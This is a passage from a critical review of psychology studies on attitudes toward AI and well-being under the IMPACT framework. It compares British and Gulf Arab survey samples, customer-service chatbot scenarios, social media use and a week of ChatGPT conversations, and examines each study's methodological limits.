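Haslam treats resistance as an obstacle to getting the full benefits of AI. That makes sense when people reject a good tool out of prejudice, but the claims handler who distrusts the assistant and checks its drafts may be protecting his customers and his own skills. Researchers who used attitudes as their outcome would count his distrust as a problem.

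Attitudes also don't capture how AI affects people who are unaware of its effects on them. Montag and colleagues mention an AI system that proposes a person's insurance premium. A customer who overpays because of such a system is worse off whatever she thinks of AI, and she may never have thought about AI at all.

Adding a question about well-being to an attitude survey may not fix this. Alshakhsi and colleagues asked how much the customer service agent would enhance people's well-being. In their factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways, this question was grouped with trust, pleasant feelings and willingness to recommend the agent. Its loadings were between 0.92 and 0.98, where 1 would mean the answers correlated perfectly with the group's common factor. The participants had only read about the agent, so they could say whether they liked the idea, but not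 whether using it for a month had improved their well-being.

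## What studies guided by the framework have found

Most studies built on IMPACT measure people's opinions of AI or of what it does for them. Most of the data appear to come from online surveys of British and Gulf Arab adults in late 2023. Few of these studies observed anyone using AI.

### Measuring attitudes toward AI

The Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) has five statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Montag and Elhai (2025) give the wording in *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*. Two statements measure acceptance ("I trust artificial intelligence" and "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind"). The other three measure fear, including "Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses", although someone could agree with that statement without being afraid of AI.

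A person should give similar answers to the statements in a scale. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, was 0.77 for both parts of ATAI in Montag and Elhai's German sample, but only 0.65 and 0.66 in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*. The main alternative to ATAI is the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), which *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* recommends over shorter scales for capturing the complexity of people's attitudes.

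Montag and Ali (2025), in *Can We Assess Attitudes Toward AI with Single Items?*, tested an even shorter measure, with one statement about having a positive attitude toward AI and another about having a negative one. In two German-speaking samples, of 151 and 386 people, the single items had moderate to large correlations with both ATAI and GAAIS. All the measures were also related to trust in ChatGPT, and ATAI acceptance predicted that trust best in the smaller sample. The ATAI result is partly circular, since one of the two acceptance statements is about trusting AI.

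Montag and Elhai's data give some support to Schepman and Rodway's case for scoring positive and negative attitudes separately. Acceptance and fear correlated at −0.50 among men and −0.53 among women, so they shared only about a quarter of their variance. In the short version, which uses a single item for each, the correlation was −0.57 among men but −0.79 among women. The short version therefore came much closer to measuring a single attitude among women, and it may miss some of their ambivalence.

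In their 2024 paper on measurement, Montag and colleagues warned that general scales can treat AI as a "monolithic" technology. They asked for measures suited to particular cultures, tests of what people know about AI as well as what they think they know, and large representative samples. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version* took a step towards more specific measures by testing two five-item scales about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, on 576 Chinese users. The British and Gulf samples were not fully representative. Both studies recruited through a commercial survey company and admitted only people who already knew of AI or used it, which would have excluded some of the people with the least contact with AI.

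### Perceived well-being in Britain and the Gulf

The study by Liebherr and colleagues came closest to the framework's original subject. Between October and December 2023, they gave 281 British adults and 281 Arab adults living in Gulf states their adapted PERMA questionnaire, on how people feel when they think about AI in their lives. The British participants averaged 5.95 out of 10 and the Gulf participants 7.42. The difference is 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Gulf participant would score higher than a randomly chosen British one about 72% of the time.

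The gap was widest for positive emotion (d = 0.89) and narrowest for relationships (d = 0.64). Gulf participants also reported less negative emotion. This is some evidence that they didn't simply prefer high numbers, because that would have raised their negative scores too. They may still have wanted to give a favourable picture.

The groups differed in more than culture. About 72% of the Gulf participants had a bachelor's degree or were studying for one, compared with 40% of the British participants, and Liebherr and colleagues did not adjust for education. Gulf participants also rated their AI competency slightly higher, at 4.35 compared with 4.08 on a six-point scale. This difference, about 0.26 standard deviations, can explain very little of the gap in perceived well-being. Within each group, one standard deviation of competency went with roughly 0.23 standard deviations of perceived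 well-being, so the difference in competency accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.84.

Liebherr and colleagues then tried to predict the scores within each group from ten variables: the Big Five traits, internal and external locus of control, AI competency, age and gender. Together, these explained 34% of the variance among British participants and 49% among Gulf participants, or 31% and 47% after correcting for the number of predictors. The standardised coefficients below are for the variables that mattered in at least one group.

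| Predictor | British | Gulf Arab |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.27 | −0.23 |
| AI competency | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Internal locus of control | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Agreeableness | 0.23 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Extraversion | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.17 |

If two British participants differ only in neuroticism, by one standard deviation, the model predicts that the more neurotic one will score 0.27 standard deviations lower, or about half a point out of ten.

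Liebherr and colleagues did not test whether culture changes the effect of personality, but the table can also be used for a rough test. Dividing each coefficient by its t value gives its standard error, which can be used to check whether the British and Gulf coefficients differ by more than chance. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors for agreeableness and about 2.3 for internal locus of control, both above the usual threshold of 1.96. For extraversion it is only 1.1, so there is little reason to think that extraversion matters more in the Gulf. With ten predictors, one or two differences above the threshold could still be due to chance, but agreeableness and locus of control are the best candidates for an interaction between Person and Culture.

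A more basic problem is that the questionnaire may have measured general well-being instead of well-being related to AI. The adaptation mentions AI only in the introduction, and the questions that follow are about things like good moods, meaning and relationships. Participants who forgot the introduction would have described their lives in general. Neurotic people tend to report less happiness whatever the subject, so the coefficient for neuroticism would then have nothing to do with AI. Liebherr and colleagues did not compare the answers with a separate measure of general well-being, which could have settled this.

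The study's questions also did not name a particular AI application, so one person may have been thinking of a navigation app and another of losing her job. The study therefore could not test Modality or Area, which Liebherr and colleagues call a significant limitation. This also weakens their explanation of the extraversion result. They suggest that outgoing people benefit more from AI communication tools, but they do not know whether anyone had such tools in mind.

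The data don't fully support their conclusion that competence with AI "enhances well-being", because people who enjoy AI probably also use it more and get better at it. The study also relied on a single self-rating of competency, the kind of measure that Montag and colleagues wanted to supplement with objective tests.

### Choice, social proof and personality

Alshakhsi and colleagues varied Modality, as they define it, in their customer service experiment with 316 British and 323 Gulf Arab participants. Each participant read all four versions in random order. The versions differed in whether they offered the choice of a human and whether they included social proof. Participants answered seven questions after each version, five of which made up the score for personal and social benefit.

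The next table shows how much each feature raised that score compared with the version that had neither. Alshakhsi and colleagues do not report standardised effects, so those in brackets are rough estimates from their means and standard deviations.

| Added feature | British | Gulf Arab |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof only | +1.09 (0.60 SD) | +0.56 (0.29 SD) |
| Freedom of choice only | +1.46 (0.82 SD) | +0.96 (0.52 SD) |
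| Both | +2.11 (1.18 SD) | +1.31 (0.72 SD) |

Both effects are substantial, and freedom of choice had the larger one in both groups. Together, the two features added less than the sum of their separate effects (2.11 against 2.55 for the British), so each partly made up for the lack of the other. They also jointly lowered the score for risks and ethical concerns by 1.30 points among the British and 0.65 in the Gulf. The published explained-variance figures, 9.5% and 15.3%, are a poor guide to the size of these effects because they include the gap between benefit and concern ratings, which was much wider in the Gulf sample.

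Social proof raised the benefit score about twice as much in Britain as in the Gulf. On its own, it lowered British concerns by 0.78 points but Gulf concerns by only 0.12, which was not significant. One possible reason is that Gulf participants started with a higher opinion of the agent, which left less room for improvement. Either way, the results do not support Alshakhsi and colleagues' argument that people in collectivist societies, such as those in the Gulf, rely more on what others do.

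Before giving ratings, participants also read illustrated definitions of freedom of choice and social proof, and each version had labels showing whether these features were present. Most people could have guessed what the researchers were interested in. Someone who sees "Freedom of Choice: No" right after "Freedom of Choice: Yes" may rate the agent lower because the contrast is so obvious, but react much less when a real company offers only a chatbot.

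Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues used the same four scenarios to study personality in *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025). Agreeable people were more favourable toward AI in both groups, and neurotic people were more afraid of it. People with an internal locus of control were more accepting, as were those with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking. Conscientiousness mattered more in the Gulf and openness more in Britain. But personality had less influence than the researchers expected, and they report that the modality "showed limited effect".

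This probably refers to the influence of personality, in which case it doesn't contradict the large effects in the table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreeable customer rates the agent 5 and a less agreeable customer rates it 4 when neither has the option of a human. If having that option adds 1.5 points for both, the scores become 6.5 and 5.5. Modality has raised both scores, but the gap is still one point, and an interaction would change the gap. On this reading, the study is evidence against an interaction between Modality and Person, at least for these variables, although a sample of 639 could have been too small to detect a small one.

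*Personality Traits vs. AI Attitudes, Ethics, and Well-Being* (Rahman, Alshakhsi and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea more support. The experiment described AI systems with low or high automation, doing tasks of low or high criticality, to British and Gulf participants. Both groups had the most ethical concerns when a highly automated system did a critical task. But the British expected the lowest well-being when the task was critical and automation was low, while Gulf participants gave higher ratings to both kinds of critical use. The British result is odd if people simply dislike handing important decisions to machines, since the highly automated version should then have scored worse.

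Personality again had modest effects, and the traits that predicted well-being varied with the design. Agreeableness predicted higher expected well-being when automation was low, and neuroticism predicted lower well-being when a highly automated system did a noncritical task. As with extraversion, these results do not show that the effects themselves differ between designs.

Rahman and colleagues count criticality, or how much is at stake, as a modality, but it seems to depend more on what people use the AI for, which the framework calls Area. Alshakhsi and colleagues first considered a scenario about self-driving cars but dropped it because fear of such cars might have masked reactions to choice and social proof. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it also suggests that Area could matter more than the features they tested.

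All three scenario papers report 316 British and 323 Arab participants, and Alshakhsi and colleagues say that their data came from a larger project, so the same people almost certainly answered all the questions. The modest effects of personality in both of Rahman's papers are therefore not independent findings, and an unusual sample would have distorted the results of all three papers. Liebherr and colleagues' participants cannot all have come from this group, because they included 126 British men and the scenario study had only 96.

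### Liking AI and using social media compulsively

In the 2026 scenario paper, people who expected AI to improve well-being also accepted it more. This is unsurprising, since both are opinions about AI. Comparing people's attitudes toward AI with a problem in their lives is a better test of whether a favourable attitude indicates well-being.

Montag and Elhai studied attitudes towards AI and problematic use of social media, which relies on AI to choose what users see. They related the study to I-PACE, a model of how addictive behaviours develop, rather than basing it on IMPACT. Among 956 German users, those who were more accepting of AI tended to have more symptoms of problematic social media use. After controlling for age, the correlation was 0.27 for men and 0.12 for women, or about 7% and 1% of the variance. It should have been negative if liking AI were a good sign of well-being.

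Montag and Elhai tested one possible explanation, that people who like AI spend longer on social media and then develop problems. They used a mediation model, which splits a relationship into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that does not. The part that ran through time spent was 0.03 and the remainder was 0.21, so time accounts for only about an eighth of the relationship. Even that assumes that attitudes come first, which a single survey cannot show.

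Montag and Elhai suggest that enthusiasm for technology in general may explain both answers, and point out that many users may not know that AI selects their feed. Some people may also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. That would help explain why fear of AI had a small positive correlation with problematic use among men (0.11), even though men who feared AI mostly accepted it less. The study is therefore weak evidence that liking AI does any harm, but better evidence that researchers should not use acceptance as a substitute for measuring well-being.

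### Five days of talking to ChatGPT

In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 52 university students in Singapore talk to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes each evening from Monday to Friday, and keep a journal for another five evenings. The order of the two activities was random. At the end of each week, the students answered questionnaires about how they were. The researchers did not design the experiment around IMPACT.

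Participants' general attitude toward AI was nearly the same after the chatbot week (3.37 on a scale from 1 to 5) and the journal week (3.40), and so was their trust in it. But they rated AI as much more empathetic after the chatbot week (68 out of 100) than after the journal week (52; d = 0.74), a difference that measuring only attitudes would have missed.

Most measures of well-being (mood, stress, loneliness, life satisfaction, sleep, anxiety, social support and connectedness) did not differ significantly between the weeks. But self-esteem was slightly lower after the chatbot (2.63 against 2.72 on a four-point scale, d = −0.29).

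Ho and colleagues treat the self-esteem result as a downside of friendly chats with AI, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, they compared ten well-being outcomes, and with ten independent tests there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant when there are no real effects. The self-esteem difference was barely significant (p = 0.045), and their own Bayesian analysis found the data about equally likely with and without a real difference. Second, they took no measurements before the experiment, so even if the difference is real, journaling may have raised self-esteem while the chatbot had no effect.

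Five short conversations are a weak test of companionship, and 52 students are too few to show whether a chatbot helps some kinds of people and harms others. Still, the study's design can show whether people feel different after using AI for a while, which the British and Gulf surveys cannot.

### Limits and proposed remedies

Nearly all the studies guided by IMPACT measured participants at a single point in time. The scenario experiments can show that a description with a human alternative gets better ratings, because every participant rated every version in random order, but they provide little evidence about real use. The findings on personality, competency and locus of control are correlational. Liebherr and colleagues recommend following people over time and adding objective measures of well-being. Alshakhsi and colleagues suggest letting participants talk to a working chatbot, comparing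 adaptive chatbots with scripted ones, and testing whether choice and social proof affect actual use.

Following people over time would help show which change came first, but would not by itself show whether one caused the other. The same problem may make a person's life worse and lead her to use a chatbot. Where practical, researchers could randomly give some real customers the option of talking to a human and measure their stress before and after.

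Both teams also want studies in more countries, which would be useful, but neither measured how collectivist its own participants were. They inferred it from where people live and from national scores by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who compared cultures. Researchers could use such scores to explain almost any result. For example, Liebherr and colleagues attribute the Gulf's optimism partly to collectivism, but Alshakhsi and colleagues cite research in which countries less comfortable with uncertainty, such as Saudi Arabia, were more cautious about automation. That research would suggest that Gulf participants should have been the more sceptical group.

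The two places differ in many other ways. Alshakhsi and colleagues mention heavy government investment in AI in the Gulf, the region's reliance on imported systems, and British media coverage of problems with AI. Their British participants were also older (41 on average, compared with 33) and more likely to be women (70%, compared with 54%). The Gulf also doesn't represent the whole Arab world. *From Locus of Control to Fear* describes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as well advanced in planning for AI, and other Arab countries as slow to adopt it. Asking each participant a few questions about individualism would at least show whether it predicts anything within a country.

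Transparency has received the least attention. *Attitude Towards AI* (Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues, 2025) reports an IMPACT-based survey of 281 British and 281 Arab participants that included questions about explainable AI, meaning systems that give understandable reasons for their output. People who thought such explanations were widely available accepted AI more, and those who thought they were scarce feared it more. But the survey measured only beliefs about transparency, and someone who already likes AI may assume that explanations exist. The outcome was again attitude rather than well-being.

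The numbers match those of Liebherr and colleagues' sample. If these are the same 562 people, the researchers could already check whether those who see AI as transparent also report that it contributes more to their well-being. Testing the effect of Transparency itself would require giving an explanation to only some users and then comparing the two groups' well-being.
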